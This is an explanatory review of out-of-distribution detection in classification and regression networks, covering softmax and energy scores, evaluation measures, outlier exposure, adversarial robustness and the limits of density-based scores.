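# Out-of-distribution detection by a single network that classifies and regresses, and its relation to adversarial robustness

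## The task, the terms and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the surrounding system can reject them, ask a person or fall back on something safer. It is needed because a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that training fits to examples, returns an output for any input of the right format. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will put a photograph of a house into one of those two classes. Most research on OOD detection concerns classifiers, which output a class. There has been less work on regression networks, which output a number, and on the connection with adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to small input changes deliberately chosen to cause an error.

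Road scenes are a standard example. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows an object detector trained on the driving dataset BDD-100k making a confident prediction for a moose, although it had no class for one. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure. Standard training treats everything outside the class list as background, so a detector may draw no box around an unknown object, and downstream software then gets no sign that the object is there.

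A network can also be falsely confident about a quantity, such as another car's path. In April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. Cars pulling out of driveways are common, and nothing in the filing suggests that the input was unfamiliar. An OOD detector does not solve the problem of confident errors on familiar inputs.

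### New classes and changed conditions

An in-distribution input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. An OOD input may belong to a class that the training data lacked, such as a moose when the training data contained none. The literature calls this semantic shift. The class may also be familiar while the conditions have changed. This is usually called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the relation p(y|x) between an input and its label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned from daytime images and has to work at night.

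Blur is a changed condition that is easy to produce in steps. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduces a test in which Claude, a model that answers questions about images, had to name the place in a photograph. It named the right bridge in Kyoto when the picture was sharp, but answered Lake Como in Italy when the picture was heavily blurred. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% across the six versions of the picture and did not indicate whether the answer was right.

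*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes at least three ways to treat a changed image of a familiar object, such as a blurred photograph. Some evaluations count all such images as OOD. Others, which aim to detect only new classes, count them all as in-distribution. Failure detection counts an image as in-distribution only if the classifier still gets it right, on the reasoning that a detector should not be penalized for rejecting an image the network would misclassify. The same detector can therefore score well or badly on the same images, depending on the convention. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which the ideal system still classifies familiar objects under changed conditions and flags only new classes. This is difficult because all the detectors that *ImageNet-OOD* examined on corrupted images also reacted to the corruption.

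Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are called near-OOD if they resemble the training data and far-OOD if they do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, chooses near-OOD datasets that have new classes but a similar style, and far-OOD datasets that also have an obviously different style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and TinyImageNet. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also applies the terms to changed conditions, calling a slight change near and a large one far.

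Papers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *OpenOOD* classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, as near to the handwritten digits of MNIST, while Valdenegro-Toro lists the same pair as far. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) observes that near-OOD typically denotes a difficult detection task. If "near" just means "hard", a finding that near-OOD inputs are hard to detect adds very little, so it is worth checking which datasets a paper counts as near.

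### What the network outputs

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers f_1, …, f_K, the logits, which can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)).

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p_y, where y is the true class. Here the loss is 0.07 if the true class is the first and 4.07 if it is the third. Training therefore raises the true class's logit relative to the others.

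Softmax has two properties that matter for detection. First, its probabilities always sum to one, so the network can express "none of these" only by spreading the probability over the known classes. Second, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so softmax discards their overall level. For example, logits of 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the probabilities above. The energy score, which is the negative log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, keeps that level.

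Cross-entropy also has no term for inputs outside the training data. Du and colleagues illustrate the consequence in two dimensions by drawing training points from three round clusters, fitting a three-way softmax classifier and mapping its confidence over the plane. The classifier is confident in large regions far from all three clusters, because it was trained only to separate the clusters, not to detect where they end.

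For regression the simplest network outputs a single number and so gives no confidence at all. A common extension has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which together describe a bell curve for the target y. Leaving aside constants, the loss for one example is

log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / σ²(x).

The first term penalizes a large variance whatever the error, and the second penalizes a small variance when the error is large. For an error of 2, the loss is 4.00 at a variance of 1, 2.39 at a variance of 4 and 3.02 at a variance of 16. For any fixed error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to output the typical squared error among similar training examples.

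### Noise in the target and ignorance of the input

That variance measures noise in the target, which researchers call data uncertainty or aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Repeated readings differ a little, and taking more of them does not make the next one less noisy. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is the network's ignorance of the input, and more data does reduce it. A network trained on one picture of a cat and a hundred of dogs will misjudge many cats, and training it on more cat pictures corrects this.

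OOD detection needs an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data, and the predicted variance does not provide one. The training loss includes only training examples, so errors at inputs far from all of them cannot push the variance up. The variance predicted there depends on weights fitted to other inputs. Suppose the noise in the targets shrinks as the input rises from 0 to 10, and the training data stop at 10. A network that has learned this trend may predict an even smaller variance at 15, where its mean could be wrong by any amount.

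Textbook pictures often show a network's uncertainty growing outside its training range. Valdenegro-Toro plots a network that learned a sine curve between −π and π, and its standard deviation widens outside that range, as it should. But he notes that two outputs and a suitable loss capture only the noise. Estimating ignorance requires changing the network's architecture, or assuming something about the architecture or its features, the internal vector that a network computes before its output layer.

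A classifier's probabilities are not a reliable sign of whether an input is out-of-distribution. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 gets a probability near one half for each because its label is in doubt, even though the image is in-distribution. A digit classifier may also give an out-of-distribution image, such as a shoe, a probability of 0.99 for one digit.

### Two senses of a single network

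In this field, "a single network that classifies and regresses" can mean two things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

"A single network that classifies and regresses" can refer to one design that suits either target. The body of the network, which computes the features, stays the same, and the engineer chooses an output layer and a loss: logits with cross-entropy for classes, or a mean and a variance with the loss above for numbers. Each trained network then either classifies or regresses. The design is attractive for OOD detection because some scores use only the features, such as the distance from a new input's features to those of the training data. These scores need no logits, so they work for both kinds of target. "Single" also distinguishes the design from a popular way to estimate ignorance, which is to train several networks and measure their disagreement.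 That takes several times the computation.

It can also refer to a joint network, which outputs a class and a number for the same input. The main case is the object detector, which returns a class and a box for each object, with four numbers giving the box's place in the image. Du and colleagues write the training loss as the classification loss plus the box loss, plus a weighted term that trains the network to tell familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. One image can be in-distribution in one region and OOD in another, so the detector has to score each object separately. In *VOS*, the score comes from the class logits, and the box selects the part of the image to score. The quiet failure described by Ilyas and colleagues matters here because a detector can't flag an object if it proposes no box for it, whereas a network for whole images can score every image.

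### From a score to a detector

A detection score s(x) is a number computed for each input x. Here a higher score means more OOD, which fits the energy score, since lower energy means more in-distribution. A detector flags x as OOD if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and otherwise accepts x and uses the network's prediction. Usually τ is chosen so that the detector accepts a fixed share, most often 95%, of in-distribution inputs outside the training set. This requires no OOD data.

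The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the K class probabilities. It is the earliest OOD method listed in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), and later methods still use it as their baseline. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score where higher means more OOD, and the logits 4, 1 and 0 from above give 0.064. The method is post-hoc, meaning that it works on a trained network without retraining. It also has every weakness of softmax described above, so it rejects ambiguous digits and accepts confident mistakes.

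Ten invented scores of this kind show how researchers measure a detector.

| Inputs | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 |
| OOD | 0.15, 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more OOD than a random in-distribution input. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. With five inputs of each kind, there are 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.15 scores higher than three of the in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.30 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five. So 22 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

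FPR95, where FPR stands for "false positive rate", is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. An accepted OOD input counts as a false positive because the convention treats in-distribution as the positive class. In the example, accepting four of the five in-distribution inputs would reach only 80%, so the threshold must accept all five, which puts it just above 0.45. The OOD inputs at 0.15 and 0.30 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

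A single in-distribution input with an unusually high score can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the in-distribution input at 0.45 had scored 0.25 instead, AUROC would rise from 0.88 to 0.92, while FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%. The measures also differ in real results. Du and colleagues applied the maximum softmax probability to a detector trained on BDD-100k and took unknown objects from the image collection MS-COCO. AUROC was 0.76, meaning that the score ordered about three in four pairs correctly, but FPR95 was 81%, meaning that it still let through about four in five unknown objects.

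Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose a system with an FPR95 of 40% receives 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 10 OOD inputs. It catches 6 of the 10 and raises 50 false alarms. A third common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on how rare OOD inputs are, and *OpenOOD v1.5* reports all three.

A detector with a high AUROC can also fail on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits, tested it on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and scored each input by how widely the predicted probabilities were spread. The AUROC was 0.97, but some items of clothing received very confident digit labels, and some malformed digits were scored as more likely to be out-of-distribution than most of the clothing.

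### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training has no loss term for unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure adds one by training the network on an auxiliary set of examples that it should treat as OOD. The loss on normal training data is still the cross-entropy. For the auxiliary outliers, the target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. With three classes, an outlier with logits 4, 1 and 0 has a loss of 2.40 against this target, and the loss falls to its minimum of 1.10 when the logits are equal. The score is still the maximum softmax probability. A variant adds an extra class K + 1 for outliers and uses its probability as the score.

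In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work that joins OOD detection and adversarial robustness, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) judge that outlier exposure generally outperforms the alternatives but makes the network depend on the kinds of outlier in its training. Valdenegro-Toro is more sceptical of a related method, which trains an extra output to separate in-distribution from OOD examples. He advises it only where the unfamiliar inputs are known in advance, because no dataset can represent every possible OOD input. The two judgements are compatible if the first describes benchmarks whose test outliers resemble the training outliers. Ilyas and colleagues likewise note that performance degrades when the test outliers differ from those used in training. Any comparison between a detector with outlier exposure and one without has to account for the extra information that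 the training outliers provide.

### Adversarial perturbations and two kinds of defence

An OOD input is unfamiliar by accident, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a deliberate small change δ to an input x, chosen so that the network's prediction for x + δ differs from its prediction for x. Two common measures of the size of δ are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each of them by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a maximum norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.66, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The first change is far smaller by the maximum norm but larger by the Euclidean norm, so a claim of robustness means little without the norm and the size limit ε.

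Attackers usually find δ with the network's own gradients. Karunanayake and colleagues found projected gradient descent more often than any other attack in this literature. In this method, the attacker starts at a random point within distance ε of x. Each step moves every coordinate slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies more than ε from x, the attacker moves it back within that distance.

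For each training example, adversarial training searches for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't guarantee robustness. The perturbation found is not provably the worst, so training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. One can only measure the resulting robustness with known attacks, and a stronger attack may later lower the figure.

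Robustness by design starts from the structure of the network. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If a network has Lipschitz constant L = 1, a perturbation of Euclidean size 0.5 moves the vector of logits by at most 0.5; with L = 100, it could move the vector by as much as 50. Nearly every standard network has some Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Robustness by design sets an upper limit on the constant in advance, most often 1. This limit makes it possible to give a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the decision for a given input.

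### Three aims that are easy to confuse

"Robust" and "reliable" cover several goals in this literature. Write f for the prediction and g for the detector's verdict, in-distribution or OOD.

A prediction is robust at x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of size at most ε. This condition only requires stability, and a wrong prediction can also be stable. Brau and colleagues therefore count an input towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable. Neither definition uses the detector g.

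Clean detection means g(x) is right for inputs that nobody has attacked. Its usual measures are AUROC and FPR95, and benchmarks such as *OpenOOD* rank detectors by it.

Robust detection means that g(x + δ) is correct for every δ of size at most ε, whether x is in-distribution or OOD. As Karunanayake and colleagues stress, the attacker follows the gradient of the detection score instead of the gradient of the classification loss. The attack can make an OOD input, such as a moose, look in-distribution, or make an in-distribution input, such as a car, look OOD so that the system keeps rejecting valid inputs.

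Success at one aim implies little about the others. A network with excellent robust prediction might label the moose as a car and keep that label under every permitted perturbation, which does not help detection. A detector could separate unattacked inputs almost perfectly and still fail when an attacker uses the gradient of its score to perturb them. Karunanayake and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for work that seeks robust prediction and clean detection with one method. Such work can achieve both aims without testing any attack on the detector.

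Whether a detector should accept an attacked input can depend on the aim of the method. In robust detection, an attacked photograph of a car is still a photograph of a car, so the detector should accept it. Some other methods use a single score to detect both OOD and attacked inputs, so they should flag the same photograph. Flagging it can therefore raise the error rate in one kind of study and lower it in the other.

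## Mathematical results on confidence, energy and density

In the two-dimensional example by Du and colleagues, a softmax classifier was confident far from all of its training points. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens generally in ReLU networks, the most common kind of network. The hidden units of a ReLU network apply the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx moves away from the origin along a ray. On almost every ray, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1.

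### Why confidence tends to 1 far from the data

At any given input, each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on (it outputs its positive input) or off (it outputs zero). While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The finitely many patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one.

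From that point on, the logits along the ray are

f_k(αx) = s_k α + a_k,

where s_k is the slope of class k along the ray and a_k is a constant. Let m be the class with the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_m) gives

p_m(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp((s_k − s_m)α + a_k − a_m)).

Every difference s_k − s_m is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and p_m tends to 1. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. These directions have zero volume if no region gives two classes the same linear part, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The proof covers convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling. Dividing all logits by a constant temperature, a popular way to soften overconfident predictions, reduces the slopes, but p_m still tends to 1.

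Some classifiers become uncertain far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) centred on the training points x_l. Far from all of these points, every bump and therefore every logit is almost zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues give an explicit distance beyond which every probability lies within ε of 1/K.

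Pixel values have a fixed range, so a ray soon leaves the set of valid images, and the theorem does not directly apply to image classifiers. Hein and colleagues tested for the effect by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. The theorem therefore applies directly to unbounded inputs, such as many sensor readings, but overconfidence on images still has to be measured.

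### From logits to the energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. They started from energy-based models, in which a function E(x, y) gives a number to each pair of input and label, and a lower number means a better match. For a fixed input, the Gibbs formula converts these numbers into label probabilities:

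p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ_j exp(−E(x, j)).

If E(x, y) = −f_y(x), this is exactly the softmax formula, so every softmax classifier already defines such a model. The energy of the input alone, E(x), is the number for which exp(−E(x)) equals the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The sum lies between its largest term and K times that term, so −E(x) lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. For ten classes, log K is about 2.3. The energy is therefore roughly the negative of the largest logit.

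Suppose a two-class network outputs the logits (10, 3) for one input and (3, −4) for another. The logits differ by 7 in each case, so both inputs get a top probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁷) = 0.9991, and softmax confidence cannot separate them. Their energies are about −10.0 and −3.0, so an energy threshold of −5 would accept the first input and flag the second as out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave confidences of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a house number from SVHN, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

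They compared the two scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10, using six OOD test sets. Energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% and lowered it on all six sets. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two sets, textures and house numbers. Energy therefore helped mainly near the 95% threshold and improved the overall ranking much less. On CIFAR-100 the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so the network still accepted almost three in four OOD inputs as in-distribution.

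Liu and colleagues also used energy in training. Starting from a trained classifier, they added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²,

where x_in is a normal training example, x_out is an auxiliary outlier, and the margins satisfy m_in < m_out. With margins of −23 and −5, for example, a training image with energy −20 costs 3² = 9, and so does an outlier with energy −8. The penalty is zero once training images lie below the lower margin and outliers above the upper one. (The candidate values printed in the paper appear to have the two margins swapped.) After ten passes through the data, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 3.3%, against 8.5% for outlier exposure with the same auxiliary images. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 47.6% and 58.1%.

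### Whether energy measures density

Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This reading needs an assumption that the derivation above did not use, namely that the logits also describe how common each input is:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z,

with the same constant Z for all inputs. Summing over the labels would then give log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and low energy would mean high density.

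Cross-entropy training gives no reason to believe the assumption. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c(x)). This factor cancels, so every class probability and every training loss stays the same, but the energy changes from E(x) to E(x) − c(x). Choosing c(x) = E(x) − g(x) therefore makes the new energy equal to any function g(x), including one that ranks all inputs in the reverse order. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) states this as a theorem. Li also co-wrote the 2020 energy paper.

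It is possible to separate the part of the energy that training controls from the part that it leaves alone. Write f̄(x) for the average of the K logits. Since log p_k = f_k + E for every class, averaging over the classes gives

E(x) = (1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x) − f̄(x).

The first term depends only on the class probabilities. For training examples, it decreases as the network becomes confident, because the logarithms of the small probabilities become very negative. This supports the claim by Liu and colleagues that training lowers the energy of in-distribution inputs. In the two-class example, the first term is −3.5 for both inputs, so the entire difference in energy comes from the average logits, 6.5 and −0.5, which have no effect on the loss.

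For a single training example, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the true class, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. A plain gradient step therefore leaves the average of the last layer's class weights at its random starting value. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights, moves that average towards zero. The average logit then becomes nearly the same for every input, and the energy adds little information to the class probabilities. The energy can still outperform the maximum softmax probability because it uses all K probabilities, not just the largest, but this is not evidence that it measures density.

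Elflein (2021) explains in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* that training a real density is much harder, because the constant Z is a sum over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute for images. Approximate methods lower the energy at training examples and raise it at samples drawn from the model. Joint energy-based models do this while also learning the classes. Elflein found that on most datasets, energy-based density models without further changes did not detect OOD inputs better than other density estimators.

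Burapacheep and Li instead restrict the classifier so that the sum of exponentials measures the density of the features. They scale every feature vector z to length 1 and give each class a mean direction μ_k, also of length 1. Their model assumes that the features of class k have a density proportional to exp(κ μ_k·z), which decreases as z turns away from μ_k. If all classes are equally common, the log of Σ_k exp(κ μ_k·z) equals the log density of z plus a constant. The fixed lengths rule out adding an arbitrary function to all the logits.

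On networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this score had an average FPR95 of 15.3% on far-OOD sets, against 38.4% for ordinary energy. On a near-OOD set the figures were 48.2% and 60.6%. The training differed as well as the score, so the gain is not due to the density formula alone. The result concerns the density that the model assumes for the features, not the density of the images. The loss is a cross-entropy on the labels, so the real features need not follow the assumed distribution. In the same comparison, ordinary energy was slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability on the near-OOD set (60.6% against 56.9%) but clearly better on the far-OOD sets.

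### Energy along the same rays

Far from the data, the logits follow s_k α + a_k, and the energy approaches −(s_m α + a_m), where m is again the class with the largest slope. If that slope is positive, the energy falls without limit and the detector rates the input as increasingly in-distribution. If it is negative, the energy rises without limit and the detector correctly flags the input as out-of-distribution. The softmax confidence tends to 1 in both cases. The table compares two networks with three classes and constants a_k = 0. The two networks' slopes differ only by a shift of 3.

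| α | Top probability, both networks | Energy with slopes 2, 1, −1 | Energy with slopes −1, −2, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | −2.35 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −10.01 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −20.00 | 10.00 |

Ordinary training does not tend to produce the harmless case. If weight decay has made the average logit constant, the logits' slopes along a ray sum to zero, so the largest slope is positive unless all of them are zero. Energy then fails on almost every ray where confidence fails.

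In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) tested networks on random inputs multiplied by 10,000 and on inputs moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. For networks trained on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned with the energy penalty, the FPR95 was 100% on both kinds of input. For Fashion-MNIST it was 38% and 82%. Explicit training on outliers had constrained the energy only near the outliers used.

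### Remedies for confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proposed making half of each training batch blurred noise images and training the network to assign equal probability to every class on them. In a stronger version, the training procedure searches within a maximum-norm distance of 0.3 from each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence at that point. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on noise and 1.000 on noise adjusted by an attacker. Training on noise without this search reduced confidence on unadjusted noise to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes, but confidence on adjusted noise remained at 0.985. Training with the search reduced them to 0.100 and 0.112, with no loss of accuracy.

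The benefit for real images depended on how much they differed from the training data. AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981 for house numbers but stayed at about 0.85 for CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. The theorem still applies because the network is still a ReLU network. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8 to 45 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

To change the limit itself, one has to change the architecture. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for OOD inputs, with the logit

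f_{K+1}(x) = Σ_i w_i h_i(x)² + b, with every w_i > 0,

where h_i(x) are the features. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, but this one grows with their square. If an ordinary logit grows as 2t and the extra one as 0.01t², the extra class overtakes it at t = 200. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can reach a limiting probability of 1, and that in ReLU networks the extra class wins on almost every ray.

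With this extra class, FPR95 was 0% on all the far-away tests. The network needs auxiliary outliers to train the class, and these seem to account for most of the improvement on realistic images. On CIFAR-10 the average FPR95 was 6.0%, compared with 5.7% for an ordinary extra class trained on the same outliers and 51.1% for a network trained without outliers. A mixture of bell curves fitted to the features of a standard network also achieved 0% on far-away inputs, but its FPR95 on realistic images was 38.0%, so good detection far from the data is weak evidence of good detection close to it.

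Rashid and colleagues also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal vector for each input, bounds the logits and so prevents confidence from tending to 1. The bound on confidence may still be high, since a gap of 7 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.9991. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because at test time it rescales with constants taken from the training data.

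### Blind spots in the last layer

Energy can also fail when the features of an OOD input are clearly unusual. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, trace one such failure to the last layer, which computes the logits as f(x) = Wᵀh(x), where W is the weight matrix. If there are more features than classes, the layer has a null space of directions δ in feature space for which Wᵀδ = 0. Two inputs whose features differ by such a δ have the same logits and therefore the same energy, however large δ is.

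For example, with three features and two classes, where f_1 = h_1 and f_2 = h_2, the feature vectors (10, 3, 0) and (10, 3, 50) both have an energy of −10.0. A network with 128 features and ten classes has at least 118 independent directions in feature space that do not change the logits. Maximum softmax probability has the same problem because it depends on the same logits. Some other detectors use this discarded part of the features as their score.

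The energy can also barely change when the features move in a direction outside the null space. Let σ_min be the smallest nonzero singular value of W. Moving the features a distance d along the corresponding right singular vector changes the logits by dσ_min, and the energy changes by at most that amount. With d = 50 and σ_min = 0.01, the energy would change by at most 0.5.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried two changes. One inserts a linear layer before the final layer to reduce the number of features, and the other adds a penalty proportional to 1/σ_min to the loss. They applied these to VOS, which Du and colleagues introduced, and Dream-OOD, which generates outlier images. Both detectors train the energy score on artificial outliers. The table gives results for the best of several settings, averaged over the OOD test sets.

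| Detector and training data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 28.2% | 0.922 | 0.948 | 128 features to 96, with penalty |
| VOS, CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 68.6% | 0.810 | 0.828 | 128 features to 114, with penalty |
| Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 42.8% | 0.881 | 0.900 | 512 features to 100 |
| Dream-OOD, ImageNet-100 | 39.3% | 36.5% | 0.918 | 0.927 | 512 features to 100, with penalty |

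The gains are moderate and do not follow the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, reducing the features to ten removes the final layer's null space, but it raised the FPR95 of VOS to 37.6% and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 92.0%. On ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes), using the penalty without the extra layer raised FPR95 from 39% to about 65%.

The diagnosis of the blind spots is correct for every score based on logits, but inserting a narrower linear layer does not remove them. Two linear layers in a row amount to a single linear map, and any linear map from 512 features to 100 logits has a null space of at least 412 dimensions. The inserted layer moves the loss of information one step earlier, so any improvement must come from the different features that the network learns when it trains with that layer.

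### Why a regression output has no energy score

Softmax depends only on the differences between a classifier's K outputs, so it discards their overall level, which the energy score uses. A regression network that outputs a single number μ(x) has no discarded information from which to define such a score.

A predicted variance does not fill the gap. The general definition of energy that Liu and colleagues start from replaces the sum over classes with an integral over all possible targets:

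E(x) = −log ∫ exp(−E(x, y)) dy.

For a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), a natural choice is E(x, y) = (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)). The integral is then √(2πσ²(x)), which gives

E(x) = −½ log(2πσ²(x)).

The energy does not depend on the mean, so if the variance is fixed, the energy is the same for every input. If the network predicts the variance, the energy depends only on that variance and falls as it grows, from −0.92 at a standard deviation of 1 to −2.31 at a standard deviation of 4. This is the wrong direction for detection, because noisier predictions would count as more in-distribution. If E(x, y) is instead defined as minus the log of the normalised bell curve, the integral is 1 and the energy is 0 for every input.

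Adding a third output c(x) to E(x, y) changes the energy to c(x) − ½ log(2πσ²(x)), which could be low for familiar inputs and high for others. But the regression loss never trains c(x), because c(x) cancels from the probability of y given x, just as a shift of all the logits cancels from softmax. Dividing the target into intervals and classifying them would provide logits and an energy, but the classification loss would likewise not determine a shift shared by all the logits.

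A regression network therefore needs a separate measure of how familiar an input is. This can be a density fitted to the inputs or their features, or the distance between the input's features and those of the training data. In a joint network, the class logits can provide an energy, but it describes the classification, not the predicted box or quantity.

### Density values depend on the coordinates

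Even a perfectly estimated density has a weakness as a detection score, because its values depend on how one records the input. Suppose in-distribution inputs are numbers x between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so a threshold of 1 flags the first input and accepts the second.

Now record the same inputs as u = x³. No information is lost, and the order of the inputs stays the same. The probability in a small interval must also stay the same, so p(x) dx = p(u) du, and with du = 3x² dx the new density is

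p(u) = 2x / (3x²) = 2 / (3x).

The density is now 3.33 for the first input and 0.83 for the second, so the same threshold reverses both of its earlier decisions, accepting the first input and flagging the second. Recording the inputs as u = x² gives a density of exactly 1 everywhere, so density cannot separate any two inputs. In many dimensions, the absolute determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces the factor 3x². A change of units multiplies all densities by the same constant and preserves their ranking, but taking logarithms of a measurement or changing the brightness curve of an image can alter the ranking.

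A ratio of two densities does not have this problem. If OOD inputs are uniform in x, with density q(x) = 1, the ratio p/q is 0.4 at the first input and 1.6 at the second. In the coordinate u, the density q becomes 1/(3x²), and the ratios are still 0.4 and 1.6, because both densities change by the same factor at each input.

This also affects the claim that energy measures density. A classifier gives an image the same logits whether we describe the image by x or by x³, as long as we convert x³ back to x before it enters the network. The energy is therefore the same in both coordinates, but the density is not. So even if a network's energy matched the log density in one coordinate system, it would not match it in most others.

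### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the most general case against these scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A detector should estimate whether an input came from another distribution, but scores based on logits measure whether the label is uncertain, and scores based on features measure how far the features are from those of the training data. The paper argues that this mismatch causes errors that a better formula for the score cannot remove.

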